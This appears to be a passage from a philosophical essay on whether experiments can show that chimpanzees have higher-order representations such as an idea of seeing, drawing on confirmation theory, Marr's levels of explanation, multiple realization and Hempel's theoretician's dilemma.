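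Crispin Wright generalised this point, as *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* (Moretti, 2012) explains. Wright separates closure from transmission. Closure means that someone with good reason to believe a premise also has good reason to believe what follows from it. Transmission means that acquiring a reason for the premise can give her a reason for the conclusion, possibly her first. Suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins, and someone sees a girl who looks just like Jessica. If the girl is Jessica, she is not Jocelyn. But the girl's looks give the observer reason to believe she is Jessica only if the observer already has some other reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, for instance that Jocelyn is abroad.

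Samir Okasha tried to express this in terms of probability. Suppose E raises the probability of H for someone who takes F for granted, but not for someone who doesn't. If H entails F, E must then lower the probability of F. This is because P(H given E) is the product of P(H given F and E) and P(F given E), so if the first factor has gone up but the product has not, the second must have gone down. Jake Chandler objected that the visitor to the zoo does not fit the model, because the stripes make a zebra more likely even if she has not ruled out a painted mule. Moretti agrees and finds the same problem in most of Wright's own examples. The matching task does not fit either, since the probability of H rose there while that of F fell. Okasha's conditions are sufficient to stop support from passing from H to F, but not necessary.

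Experiments on animals often take first-order representations for granted in the way Wright describes. Premack and Woodruff had to assume that Sarah could make out what her photographs showed before they could treat her choices as evidence that she understood what the actor wanted. Arguing from her understanding of the actor to her ability to make out the photographs would have been circular. It would also have been unnecessary, because her correct choices are direct evidence that she could tell the photographs apart. Most behavioural evidence likewise supports F without relying on H, so the rule is rarely the best reason to believe F.

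### Why evidence does not pass up

Hempel also considered the converse of his condition, that whatever confirms a hypothesis confirms everything from which the hypothesis follows. Scientists often seem to reason this way. As Sprenger notes, they first tested general relativity by checking its prediction that massive bodies bend light. But a theory of evidence that accepts both conditions lets any observation confirm anything. For example, observing a chimpanzee beg confirms that it begged. By the converse condition, the observation also confirms that the chimpanzee begged *and* that it will rain tomorrow, because the simpler statement follows from the longer one. By the special consequence condition, it then confirms that it will rain tomorrow. Hempel kept the special consequence condition and gave up its converse. Povinelli and Henley's rule is similar, since it treats evidence for higher-order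 representations as evidence for first-order ones, but not the reverse.

Evidence for F can raise or lower the probability of H. Roche and Shogenji illustrate this with a pack of cards. Every diamond is red, but seeing that a card is a heart makes it certain that the card is red and impossible that it is a diamond. If a trustworthy witness reports only that the card is red, the probability that it is a heart rises from 1/4 to nearly 1/2. It can't go higher on that evidence, because diamonds are red too.

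Learning that a chimpanzee begs from the caretaker facing it on nearly every trial is much like being told that a card is red. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that H entails F here too, and start with the same probabilities as in the matching task: 0.1 for H, 0.6 for first-order-only and 0.3 for neither. A chimpanzee that understands seeing would beg this consistently with a probability of 0.9, and so would one that had only learned what people do when they face it. For a chimpanzee that registered nothing about which way people faced, the probability would be 0.05.

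The products are 0.09, 0.54 and 0.015, which add up to 0.645. The probability of F rises from 0.70 to 0.98, so the begging is strong evidence for first-order representations. The probability of H rises only from 0.10 to 0.14, while that of the first-order-only hypothesis rises from 0.60 to 0.84. The odds of H against the first-order-only hypothesis are 1 to 6 both before and after the experiment.

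Repeating the experiment would hardly raise the probability of H. The experiment leaves the probability of H given F at 1/7, so even complete certainty about F would raise H only to 1/7, or about 0.143, and one session has already raised it to 0.140. That small gain came from nearly ruling out the possibility that the chimpanzee registers nothing, which made H and first-order-only both rise in proportion to their starting probabilities.

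Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For the begging, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. For the first choice of BB in the matching task, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds in favour of H from 1:6 to 3:2.

### Reading an entailment into the evidence

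Salay attributes to Povinelli and Henley an inference from strong evidence to entailment. They don't make that inference, but it would be a mistake. If F were 99% probable whenever H was true, evidence that made H 95% probable would make F at least 94% probable. Strong evidence for H would then, in practice, be strong evidence for F, even though H would not entail F.

Ruling out H without F requires a far stronger premise, that F is at least as probable as H on every possible piece of evidence. One possible piece of evidence is the discovery of an animal that has higher-order representations and no first-order ones, which would give H a probability of 1 and F a probability of 0. The premise can therefore be true only if such an animal had zero probability from the start. Researchers cannot learn this by finding that the probabilities of H and F rise together in every experiment they run.

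### Choosing the right rival

If H entails F, the two are not competitors, and F can never be less probable than H. So a sceptic cannot reject the higher-order explanation just because chimpanzees more probably have first-order representations than higher-order ones. The same comparison would be just as true of an adult human who could explain at length what other people see.

H's rival is the first-order-only hypothesis, which, unlike F, can become less probable than H. After the animal in the matching task first chooses BB, the probability of the first-order-only hypothesis has fallen to 0.22, and H is now more probable at 0.33. Comparing H with F, which has a probability of 0.56, would wrongly suggest that the higher-order explanation is the less probable of the two rivals.

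Comparing H with its denial can mislead in the opposite direction. The chimpanzee's begging is about one and a half times as probable if H is true as if it is false, which looks like modest evidence that the chimpanzee understands seeing. But the difference arises only because one way for H to be false is that the chimpanzee registers nothing about the caretakers. The begging is no more probable under H than under the first-order-only hypothesis.

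The first-order-only hypothesis has no advantage over H either. If first-order representations are enough to produce the begging, the begging is equally probable under both hypotheses. The odds of 1 to 6 were an assumption, and someone who began by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.35 would end with both at 0.49. Anyone who prefers the first-order-only hypothesis after such an experiment must have some other reason, such as an argument from simplicity.

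To change the odds, experimenters need a result that is more probable under one of these two hypotheses than under the other. Povinelli and Henley say that no test of how animals master tools could support a strong inference to higher-order reasoning. In effect, they are claiming that no such test can produce a result of this kind. That claim does not follow from H entailing F, because H also entails F in the matching task, where a single choice multiplied the odds by nine.

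## Orders of representation and levels of explanation

Salay restates Povinelli and Henley's rule about evidence as a rule about levels of explanation. She quotes their sentence about strong evidence to support her claim that "necessity relations between levels of explanation" run from the top down. But first-order and higher-order representations are two kinds of things a mind might contain, while levels of explanation correspond to different questions about the same mind.

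### Marr's three levels

The levels come from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who argued in his book *Vision* that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires three descriptions of it. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level describes what the register does and why. It adds, because shoppers expect prices to combine by certain rules. Buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and neither the order of the goods nor dividing them into two piles changes the total. The middle level describes how the register adds. It includes a way to represent numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These can differ even when the algorithm is the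 same, since a child adding with a pencil may follow the same steps as a register built from transistors.

Marr's four rules do not quite define addition, though he thought they did. A register that took the cube root of each price, added the roots and cubed the sum would obey all four, yet it would charge $8 for two $1 items. Knowing some of the rules a system obeys may therefore not be enough to determine what it does, let alone how it does it.

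Representations belong to the middle level. For Marr, a representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for the same number, but powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary. Multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Similarly, the measure of variety that baboons seem to use makes two displays easy to compare but hides which icons match.

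Penn and colleagues call the middle level of explanation "representational", but Salay prefers Marr's word "algorithmic" because cognitive scientists use "representational" in so many other ways.

| Level | Marr's name | Penn and colleagues' name | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Computational theory | Functional | What does it do, and why? | Adds prices |
| Algorithmic | Representation and algorithm | Representational | By what procedure? | Arabic numerals, added from the right with carrying |
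| Implementation | Hardware implementation | Physical | In what material? | Gears or transistors |

The top levels don't match exactly. Marr wanted an argument that the task is the right one for the circumstances, while Penn and colleagues mainly want an accurate account of what each species can do.

### Two kinds of representation at one level

At the functional level, the chimpanzee in the standard example begs from the caretaker who is facing it. Two rival accounts describe how it does this. In one, the chimpanzee goes directly from the way a face is turned to what people facing that way tend to do. In the other, it first works out that the caretaker can see. Both procedures include a first-order representation of the face, and the second adds a higher-order representation of seeing. Both accounts are at the algorithmic level, even though a thought about seeing is more abstract than a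 representation of a face.

Povinelli and Henley themselves put both orders at the algorithmic level. Their hypothesis, which they call a "representational-level account", attributes the differences between human and animal abilities to the kinds of representation each mind has. Salay quotes this description one page before her restatement.

Povinelli and Henley's sentence compares two kinds of representation, not a behaviour and its mechanism. Salay's restatement may seem natural because "higher-order" can also describe a task. She often writes of second-order behaviour, such as judging whether an approaching car leaves enough time to cross the road, which involves comparing two distances. If the higher-order item is the behaviour and the first-order item is part of the mechanism that produces it, the orders do correspond to the levels of explanation.

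Salay's explanation of her restatement changes the claim again. She says that if first-order relations can account for an animal's complex tool use, there is no warrant for positing higher-order representations, such as one of gravity. This principle is a way to choose between two algorithmic explanations of one function. It might be a good principle, but it doesn't imply that anything at one level makes anything at another level necessary.

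### What a function requires and what a mechanism settles

Anyone who knows what a system does can infer that it has some mechanism capable of doing it, but not which one, because different mechanisms can do the same thing. Philosophers call this multiple realization. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued that a mammal and an octopus can very probably both be hungry even though their nervous systems are in different physical and chemical states. Jerry Fodor made a similar point about economics in *Special Sciences* (1974). People can pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, so a law about monetary exchange could be true even though the physical events it covers have little in common.

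Putnam and Fodor were writing about differences in material. Marr gives the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. But different algorithms can also perform the same function, so the functional level does not determine the algorithmic level.

In the other direction, from mechanism to function, the connection is much tighter. A complete description of a mechanism's parts, their states and how they interact, together with a description of the environment, settles what the system does. Two systems with the same complete mechanism in the same environment therefore cannot differ in function. Philosophers say that function supervenes on mechanism and environment together.

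The environment matters because the same mechanism can do different things in different settings. Suppose the output voltage of an electronic gate is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If the devices around it treat a high voltage as "true", the gate computes "and". If they treat a high voltage as "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Anyone who thinks functions also depend on history, as when biologists say that hearts evolved to pump blood, would have to include it too.

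Settling what a system does is different from causing it. Salay points out that the forward movement of her feet does not cause her to move forward, because it is part of her moving. She concludes that neural mechanisms are constituents of behaviour, not causes of it. However, one part of a system can cause changes in another, so a representation in a chimpanzee's brain could cause its hand to move even if the representation and the movement are both parts of its begging.

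Salay's claim that necessity runs only from the top down therefore needs qualifying. A function requires some mechanism that can perform it, but the mechanism need not contain first-order representations or any other particular part. Necessity also runs upwards, because the complete mechanism and its environment determine the function. Salay would be right if she meant only that one part of a mechanism, such as a representation of a face, does not guarantee the whole function. Povinelli and Henley's rule does not depend on any of this, because it relates two kinds of representation within one algorithm.

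Supervenience also implies that if two systems behave differently in the same environment, their mechanisms must differ somewhere. Systems that behave the same way may still have different mechanisms.

### Three ways to multiply

Imagine three sealed devices that each multiply two digits from 1 to 9. The table device stores the answers to all 81 problems and looks up the one it needs. The adding device starts from zero and adds the first number repeatedly, so for 7 × 8 it adds 7 eight times. The long-multiplication device uses the method children learn at school. It looks up the product of each pair of digits in its own table, puts the results in the right columns and adds them. All three devices give the same answers to the 81 problems.

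| Test | Table | Repeated addition | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 56, after one look-up | 56, after eight additions | 56, after one look-up |
| 2 × 9 and 9 × 2 | One look-up each | Nine additions, then two | One look-up each |
| 47 × 36 | No answer | 1,692, after 36 additions | 1,692, after four look-ups and some adding |
| Stored answer to 7 × 8 is wrong | Wrong on that problem only | Has no stored answers | Wrong on that problem and on many larger ones |

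Timing can identify the adding device. If each look-up or addition takes one second, the adding device needs nine seconds for 2 × 9 but only two for 9 × 2, while the other devices need one second for either. Slower answers for larger digits would be weaker evidence, because a table might have slower access to rarely used entries. But slower access would not easily explain why reversing the numbers changes the time in the same way for every pair.

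Mistakes also help distinguish the two devices. If the adding device has a 1% chance of skipping each addition, it will get 9 × 2 wrong about 2% of the time and 2 × 9 about 9% of the time. When it skips one addition in 7 × 8, it answers 49. If the table device has 54 stored as the answer to 7 × 8, it will give that answer every time but still answer 8 × 7 correctly.

On single digits, however, neither response times nor mistakes can distinguish the table device from the long-multiplication device, because long multiplication of two digits is a single look-up. An experimenter therefore has to try larger numbers. The table device has no entry for 47 × 36, so a correct answer of 1,692 rules it out. A wrong entry in the long-multiplication device also produces predictable errors in larger products. If the device stores 54 for 7 × 8, it gives 1,784 for 47 × 38, which is 2 too low, and 3,881 for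 47 × 83, which is 20 too low because the mistake falls in the tens column.

The table could be larger than it seemed. A table for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 999 would need 998,001 entries, and it would still have no answer to 1,000 × 2. Each correct answer to a new and larger problem makes the remaining possible tables less plausible, but no finite set of correct answers can rule out all of them, and opening the device would be a more direct test.

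Long multiplication requires the products of single digits, much as an analogy requires the relations it compares. A device could find those products by repeated addition, without a table. Success on single digits is therefore strong evidence that the device has some way of finding their products, but poor evidence that it can do long multiplication. Although long multiplication depends on single-digit products, an experimenter can still test for it with larger numbers. Povinelli and Henley disagree with other researchers about whether an equivalent test exists for animal minds.

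Vision scientists have used this kind of evidence to choose between real algorithms. Marr observes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of the task. Marr reports that perceptual experiments proved that the brain does not use the first and provided the best evidence that it uses roughly the second.

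People's errors can also reveal how they represent something. Marr cites Stevens (1979), who found that people make errors of about the same size whatever the orientation of the surface they are judging. Stevens inferred that they represent its slant as an angle rather than, for example, as the cosine of the angle. If they used the cosine, which changes very slowly near zero degrees, an error of 0.01 would correspond to about 8 degrees for a surface facing the viewer directly, but only 0.7 degrees for one slanted at 60 degrees.

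Comparative psychologists used the same method when they reduced the baboons' displays from sixteen icons to two. Penn and colleagues note that variety influences people's judgements too, but most people treat a display with any variety as "different". So the pattern of judgements across displays is more informative than success on one kind of display.

The psychologist Edward Wasserman objected that Penn and colleagues were inconsistent in claiming both that human and animal reasoning differ in kind and that the difference is one of degree. They replied that he had overlooked Marr's levels. In their view, species differ in degree in how closely their representations resemble those of a system that combines symbols by rules, and this produces differences in kind in what they can do. The multiplication example shows that this reply is coherent. Adding rules for columns and carrying to an 81-entry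 table is a modest change in the algorithm, but it turns a device that can solve 81 problems into one that can multiply any two numbers.

### From "acts as if" to "represents"

According to Povinelli and Henley, many reports of tool use in the wild stay at the functional level, describing what the animals do with tools and how it benefits them. Elisabetta Visalberghi's experiments on captive capuchin monkeys, published from 1989 onwards, marked an important change. She investigated what kinds of causal information the monkeys relied on, which is a question about the algorithmic level.

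Povinelli accuses his colleagues of often confusing the two levels. He says everyone agrees that animals *act as if* they have certain higher-order representations, but that his colleagues slip into claiming, without the necessary evidence, that these representations "actually play a causally efficacious role" in the animal's thinking.

At the functional level, for example, most of the chimpanzees in his own rope experiment learned to compensate for the fact that pulling one end of an untied rope would not transfer enough force to the block. This description mentions force, but the chimpanzees may not have represented it. They could have learned that the block stays put when they pull one length of rope and moves when they pull two.

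Jelbert and colleagues (2019) made a similar claim about weight, concluding from an experiment with New Caledonian crows that humans are not the only animals able to represent weight as a causal mechanism. Ty Henley asks whether the crows represented weight in this sense or only the effort needed to lift an object, which they can feel. Both are possible algorithmic-level explanations. "The crow represents weight" is therefore ambiguous even to someone who distinguishes the levels of explanation, since it could refer to a first-order representation of effort or a higher-order representation of a cause.

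Povinelli and Henley quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show that a system can perform a function without understanding it. Dennett summarized Alan Turing's achievement in 2009 by writing that, to be a perfect computing machine, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is". He was adapting a sentence by a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin, who thought it absurd that a perfect machine could exist without anyone knowing how to make it. The adding device fits Dennett's remark because it gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as to 8 × 7, as if it knew that order does not matter in multiplication, but none of its parts represents this fact.

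Dennett's remark shows only that such a system is possible. A mathematician, who knows that the order doesn't matter, also gives the same answer to both problems. Concluding that the crow has no higher-order idea of weight because it could do this without one is as much a mistake as concluding that an animal represents something because it acts as if it does. In both cases, the researcher needs evidence that distinguishes between algorithms.

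Functional descriptions are also less neutral than Povinelli's contrast suggests. Ned Block points out that the same movements could be throwing if they had one mental cause, or a dance to shake off ants if they had another. Likewise, describing a chimpanzee as begging already implies something about what it wants. Researchers trying to describe only what an animal does may therefore make claims about its mind before they begin to explain its behaviour. Salay thinks that Povinelli and Henley themselves confuse levels when they discuss human reasoning.

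### How independent the levels are

Marr claimed that the levels are loosely coupled, not completely separate. The hardware affects which algorithms are practical. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, which favours doing things one at a time. The brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as neurons, which makes it easier to do many things at once. But Marr also thought that no amount of information about neurons could replace a theory of the task. To understand how people see depth with two eyes, he insisted, one also has to know which assumptions about the world make it possible to match the two images.

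Other philosophers have doubted that minds are multiply realized as often as Putnam and Fodor supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the usual examples depend on describing mental states such as hunger so broadly that an octopus and a human can share them, but describing brains so finely that no two are alike. Bechtel and Mundale observed that neuroscientists instead identify corresponding brain areas across species, partly by what those areas do, and routinely study monkeys to learn about humans.

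Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett replied in 2009 that multiple realization is common even in closely related brains. For example, people with normal colour vision can have slightly different light-sensitive pigments in their eyes. But Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), count a physical difference as a different realization only if it affects how the system performs the function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't count. They argue that by this standard multiple realization is much rarer than philosophers have assumed.

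The table and adding devices meet this stricter standard, since they find their answers in different ways. They also take different amounts of time, so whether they perform the same function depends on whether the function includes timing. If it consists only of giving the right answers to the 81 problems, both devices perform it. If it includes how long each answer takes, they perform different functions, but a third device with another algorithm might match the times of one of them. A more detailed description of the function leaves fewer possible mechanisms, but may still leave more than one. This is enough to block a direct inference from what an animal does to how it does it, even if Polger and Shapiro are right that multiple realization is rare among actual brains.

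In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver object to a different kind of independence. They argue that explaining an ability by dividing it into simpler ones gives an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. If a psychologist says that people store two relations and then compare them, the explanation is wrong unless something in the brain does the storing and comparing. Daniel Weiskopf replied in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that a psychological model can explain behaviour even if its components do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. For instance, a single memory store in a model might correspond to activity spread over many areas that also do other things.

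Piccinini and Craver's view is compatible with multiple realization, because different brains could fill in the same sketch differently. However, it implies that psychologists can't study the algorithmic level without regard to the brain. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a newer view called "fine-grained functionalism", which still defines minds by what their parts do but gives low-level biology a larger role. On either view, evidence about the brain could help decide whether a chimpanzee represents seeing or only posture when both hypotheses predict the same begging.

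## The argument that first-order representations always suffice

A chimpanzee could choose the right caretaker by a procedure that may or may not include a thought about seeing. An experimenter could tell the multiplying devices' procedures apart by trying larger numbers. Povinelli argues that comparative psychologists have no equivalent method, because first-order representations are enough for success in every test of the kind they use. This argument is the core of his Asymmetric Dependency Problem.

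### The premises

Applied to the two caretakers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To represent a caretaker as seeing, a chimpanzee must also have first-order representations, such as one of her face.
2. Any test must present cues that the chimpanzee can detect, since it cannot perceive another's seeing directly. It must use these cues whether or not it thinks about seeing.
3. First-order representations of the cues, combined with an expectation about what people do when those cues are present, are sufficient to produce the choice that counts as success.
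4. Therefore, the choice does not require a representation of seeing.

An animal makes the same gesture whether a face leads it to expect food directly or by way of a thought about seeing. Povinelli applies the argument to any test in which an animal must predict what others will do, and Povinelli and Henley extend it to any test in which one learns to handle objects. They leave open whether some other kind of test could succeed.

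If the argument is sound, first-order states alone could explain success in such a test, so success is not *unique* evidence of higher-order states. A chimpanzee that passes may still have higher-order states, and may have used them even if it didn't need to.

Povinelli accepts this limit, writing that he and Vonk never claimed that higher-order states were causally inert in humans or other animals. Elsewhere he is less careful and concludes that such states "do no causal work above and beyond" what first-order states already do, although the premises show only that they need not do any additional causal work. For the same reason, the argument does not support Penn and colleagues' hypothesis that only humans have higher-order representations, and Povinelli treats that hypothesis as a separate claim.

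Success on a task can still be some evidence for higher-order representations, because first-order representations may make that success possible but unlikely, as in the invented matching task.

Povinelli overlooks this possibility in what he calls the Experimental Necessity Dilemma. His colleagues turned to experiments because everyday observations of apes had not settled the question. He argues that if they now defend their results as at least consistent with higher-order thinking, they must admit that the everyday observations were also consistent with it, and that the experiments were unnecessary. But two observations can both be consistent with a hypothesis and support it to different degrees. An experiment that tests the effect of a caretaker's eyes separately from that of her posture can exclude explanations that everyday observations cannot.

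### Familiar enough to understand, new enough to be a test

Experimenters usually respond to such worries by adding control conditions. A control can show that the chimpanzee does not rely on one particular cue, such as posture, but no set of controls can remove every cue. Povinelli points out that without any cues, even a subject known to be capable of thinking about seeing would fail, because it could not tell who could see.

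Experimenters also use objects that the animals have never encountered, so that they cannot rely on past experience. Povinelli and Henley object that nobody knows how unfamiliar the objects should be. The objects must be similar enough to familiar ones for the animal to make sense of the task, but different enough that it cannot solve the task with what it has already learned. Povinelli and Henley call this an "unprincipled titration", after the chemist's procedure of adding one solution to another drop by drop until a reaction is complete. Psychologists have nothing like the chemist's colour indicator to show when a task is new enough, so they have to rely on intuition.

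When Povinelli raised this objection at a lecture in Salzburg, the psychologist Michael Tomasello interrupted him to ask how chimpanzees in Tomasello's laboratory could have had a representation of the small transparent Plexiglas barriers used there, since they had never seen them before. Povinelli answers that first-order representations are abstract enough to cover new examples, and a chimpanzee that has spent years among windows, walls and bushes may find a new barrier fairly familiar.

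Many researchers attach special importance to success on the first trial, as Povinelli once did. He now thinks it is no more informative than success on the twenty-second, since an animal may come to the experiment with the relevant expectations. Povinelli and Henley add that the experimenter defines what counts as a trial, and the animal may not divide events the same way. A chimpanzee that pulls one end of an untied rope can see the other end move out of reach and then slip off the peg, and it may learn from each of these events before the trial is over.

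The objection is strong against novelty judged by eye, but weaker against novelty that experimenters have measured. An animal trained to respond to one stimulus generally responds less to others the less similar they are, a decline psychologists call a generalisation gradient. Povinelli and Henley use such gradients to explain why new ropes are never wholly new, but an experimenter could measure a gradient first and use it to predict how well the animal will do with a new object. If the animal did far better than predicted, that would suggest it was using something more abstract than the measured similarity, but not yet that this was an idea of force or seeing.

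In *Animal mindreading*, Cecilia Heyes (2014) describes much the same difficulty as Povinelli, calling it the "observables" problem, but she is less pessimistic about it. She recommends training animals to tell two situations apart, then testing them on variations that separate the cues to find out which ones matter to the animal. If researchers also have theories that specify which cues each mental process uses, they can work out which process is responsible. Such theories are harder to obtain than the test results because, she thinks, researchers no longer agree on what they mean when they say an animal understands "seeing".

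### Where the expectation comes from

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. The claim that thoughts about other minds depend on first-order representations is a well-supported generalisation, but it isn't true by definition. Povinelli needs only the weaker claim that the animal must pick up some cue during the test, which even his critics grant. Marta Halina (2015) points out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that mindreading, the usual name for working out what others think or perceive, is not telepathy.

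The argument depends more on the third premise. A mindreading chimpanzee must detect the caretaker's face, but it is less obvious that it must already have an expectation linking the face directly to food. Halina grants that it must. If the chimpanzee knows that a person facing it can see, and that people who can see it beg will feed it, then it also knows that a person facing it will feed it. But it could have learned this last fact from experience or inferred it from the other two. A chimpanzee with no concept of seeing cannot make that inference, so it must get the expectation some other way.

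The two-bucket test that Povinelli and Vonk proposed in 2003 relies on this difference. The chimpanzee has worn the opaque red bucket but has never watched anyone else wear one, so without an idea of seeing, it seems to have no basis for predicting how someone wearing the bucket will behave.

Kristin Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, repeats her earlier objection that the chimpanzee does have something to go on. It may have learned only that whoever wears the red bucket cannot do things. Penn and Povinelli had replied in 2007 that bumping into walls differs from failing to respond to a gesture, and that to connect them the chimpanzee would have to realise that the wearer cannot see. Povinelli has since become much less confident about the proposals he made with Vonk. Still, the disagreement is about what a chimpanzee could learn from wearing a bucket. The third premise is therefore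 a claim about the experience and abilities of particular animals, and has to be defended for each test. It does not follow from the fact that higher-order states depend on first-order ones.

Sceptics can always construct a first-order explanation. Michael Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, describes a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may think that the dog sees the bone, because its eyes are open and nothing is in the way, and that it runs after bones it sees. Or she may think only that it runs after a bone whenever its eyes are open and nothing is in the way. The second explanation uses the same observations without attributing a mental state to the dog. Philosophers call it the complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis.

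Roche adds another rival explanation, that an animal might use its own experience to predict what others will do without attributing any experience to them. Suppose a teacher shows a student two lines of equal length that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and predicts that the student will call them unequal. The teacher may have thought about how the lines look to the student, or he may have noticed only how they look to him and have learned that people who face such lines say whatever matches his own impression. An animal that did the latter would not be mindreading, but this would not help the first-order-only hypothesis, because an animal that represents how things look to it has a higher-order representation of its own mental state.

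### The theoretician's dilemma

Halina agrees that every explanation in terms of mindreading has a counterpart without it, but denies that this problem is specific to research on animals. In 1958 Carl Hempel described a similar problem for science as a whole. Suppose psychologists say that going without water makes an animal thirsty, and that thirst makes it drink. If this works, a law could connect hours without water to drinking without mentioning thirst. Theoretical terms that serve their purpose, Hempel wrote, "can be dispensed with", and terms that don't are no use anyway, so science seems never to need any. Hempel called this the theoretician's dilemma. He was responding to B. F. Skinner, who had argued on similar grounds that psychologists should not explain behaviour by inner causes.

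Halina applies Hempel's argument to chimpanzees, treating the chimpanzee's idea of seeing like a theoretical term in science. The idea connects faces with food, and a rule that connects them directly could replace it. No single experiment can exclude such a rule, however well designed, just as no single experiment on drinking can exclude a law that leaves out thirst. Hempel himself concluded that scientists need not give up theoretical terms just because they could do without them. Halina recommends the same attitude to the chimpanzee's idea of seeing, and describes Povinelli's position as a "second-order behaviorism" about what animals understand of one another.

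Povinelli replies that he is no behaviourist. Behaviourists say that science can explain behaviour without mental states, whereas he insists that chimpanzees have many first-order ones. But Halina had already said that Povinelli is sceptical only about the theoretical concepts psychologists attribute to animals, not about those they use themselves. His reply also points to a problem with his own view. He credits a chimpanzee called Candy with a representation of how a coconut can crush a mango, which lasts while she looks away at a squabble. Skinner could have replaced that representation with a law connecting what Candy experienced earlier to what she does now. If the mere possibility of such a replacement meant that there was no evidence for higher-order states, there would be no evidence for first-order states either.

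But the comparison with Hempel doesn't show that chimpanzees have an idea of seeing. Scientists can keep or drop the word "thirst" depending on what they want from a theory, but whether an idea of seeing plays any part in a chimpanzee's thinking doesn't depend on what they want. Halina suggests judging the two hypotheses by how well they serve researchers' aims, and thinks the mindreading hypothesis currently does better. That is a sensible way to choose a working hypothesis, but a useful hypothesis may still be wrong about how the chimpanzee makes its choice.

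*The Logical Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma* (Clatterbuck 2018) examines the view that the ability to theorise, much as scientists do, was a key innovation in human evolution. On that view, Hempel's question about what theoretical terms are good for is also about what human minds gained from theorising. Clatterbuck answers that theoretical terms let thinkers extend what they know, either to new cases of the same kind or from one kind of case to another.

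A blog review, *Hayley Clatterbuck, The Logic Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma* (2018), criticises one version of this answer. Clatterbuck, following the philosopher John Earman, says that evidence can support a theory, which then predicts something nobody would have predicted without it. The reviewer objects that if the theory entails the prediction, the prediction is at least as probable as the theory given the evidence, so a reasoner could skip the theory. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner without the theory would have thought of the prediction or known what probability to give it.

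The same reviewer finds the extension from one kind of case to another more promising, and illustrates it with work by Biwei Huang, a graduate student. Huang used brain scans from one laboratory to estimate how strongly some brain regions influence others, and found influences that distinguished autistic people from a comparison group. These estimates also helped classify people scanned in other laboratories. According to the reviewer, comparing the correlations between scan signals did not work as well. The strength of an influence is not directly visible in a scan, but inferring it let Huang apply findings from one set of scanners and people to another. An idea of seeing could help a chimpanzee in the same way, if it let the animal apply what it had learned about turned backs to closed doors.

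### What the representation is about

Cameron Buckner thinks, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, that both sides have misidentified the problem. People recognise cows by their shape, their mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a good enough cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool anyone. The thought "cow" therefore occurs more reliably with these cues than with cows. A sceptic could conclude that nobody thinks about cows, only about a combination of looks, sounds and smells.

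Hardly anyone accepts that we think only about cues and never about cows, so a theory of representation has to explain how a thought can be about cows when the thinker detects them only through cues. Buckner asks why the same explanation should not apply to a chimpanzee that detects seeing only through faces, eyes and barriers. Those who deny that the chimpanzee represents seeing need to identify a relevant difference between it and the person looking at a cow. Otherwise, their doubts apply to people as much as to animals, as does the suspicion that we might all be brains in vats.

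The answer depends on what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Penn and Povinelli (2007) proposed a lenient test, on which a state in one animal's mind carries information about another's mental state if the two vary together in a generally reliable way, so that the first animal can use one to infer the other. They accepted that an animal would meet this test if it treated very different-looking behaviours as the same when the same mental state lay behind them. Andrews distinguishes this standard from a stronger one, on which the animal must represent the state *as* mental. An experimental result could meet the lenient standard without meeting the stronger one.

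Buckner's own proposal reworks an idea Fred Dretske put forward in 1986. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs captures what its representation is about. A person who discovers that cows leave a certain hoofprint can add it to the cues for "cow", and the representation is still about cows. By this standard, if a chimpanzee kept adding new cues for seeing and dropped those that misled it, there would be some reason to say it was thinking about seeing. A sceptic might prefer another standard, and better experiments alone could not show which is right.

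Povinelli and Henley argue that if critics reject the distinction between first-order and higher-order representations altogether, experiments would be pointless, since researchers could ask people to describe what an animal was doing and attribute any higher-order ideas in the description to the animal. Buckner, however, accepts the distinction and asks where the line falls. Povinelli's answer is that higher-order ideas cut across particular perceptual relations and are not reducible to them. This answer would need to be more precise to exclude a chimpanzee that groups turned backs, closed eyes and opaque screens together.

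Some representations may also fall between the two kinds. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask what someone could represent that would let her track, within limits, other people's perceptions, knowledge and even false beliefs without representing these states as such. A chimpanzee with such a system would do more than respond to postures but would lack an adult human's idea of seeing. We would miss this possibility if we asked only whether the chimpanzee represents seeing or behaviour.

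### A hypothesis that can fit any result

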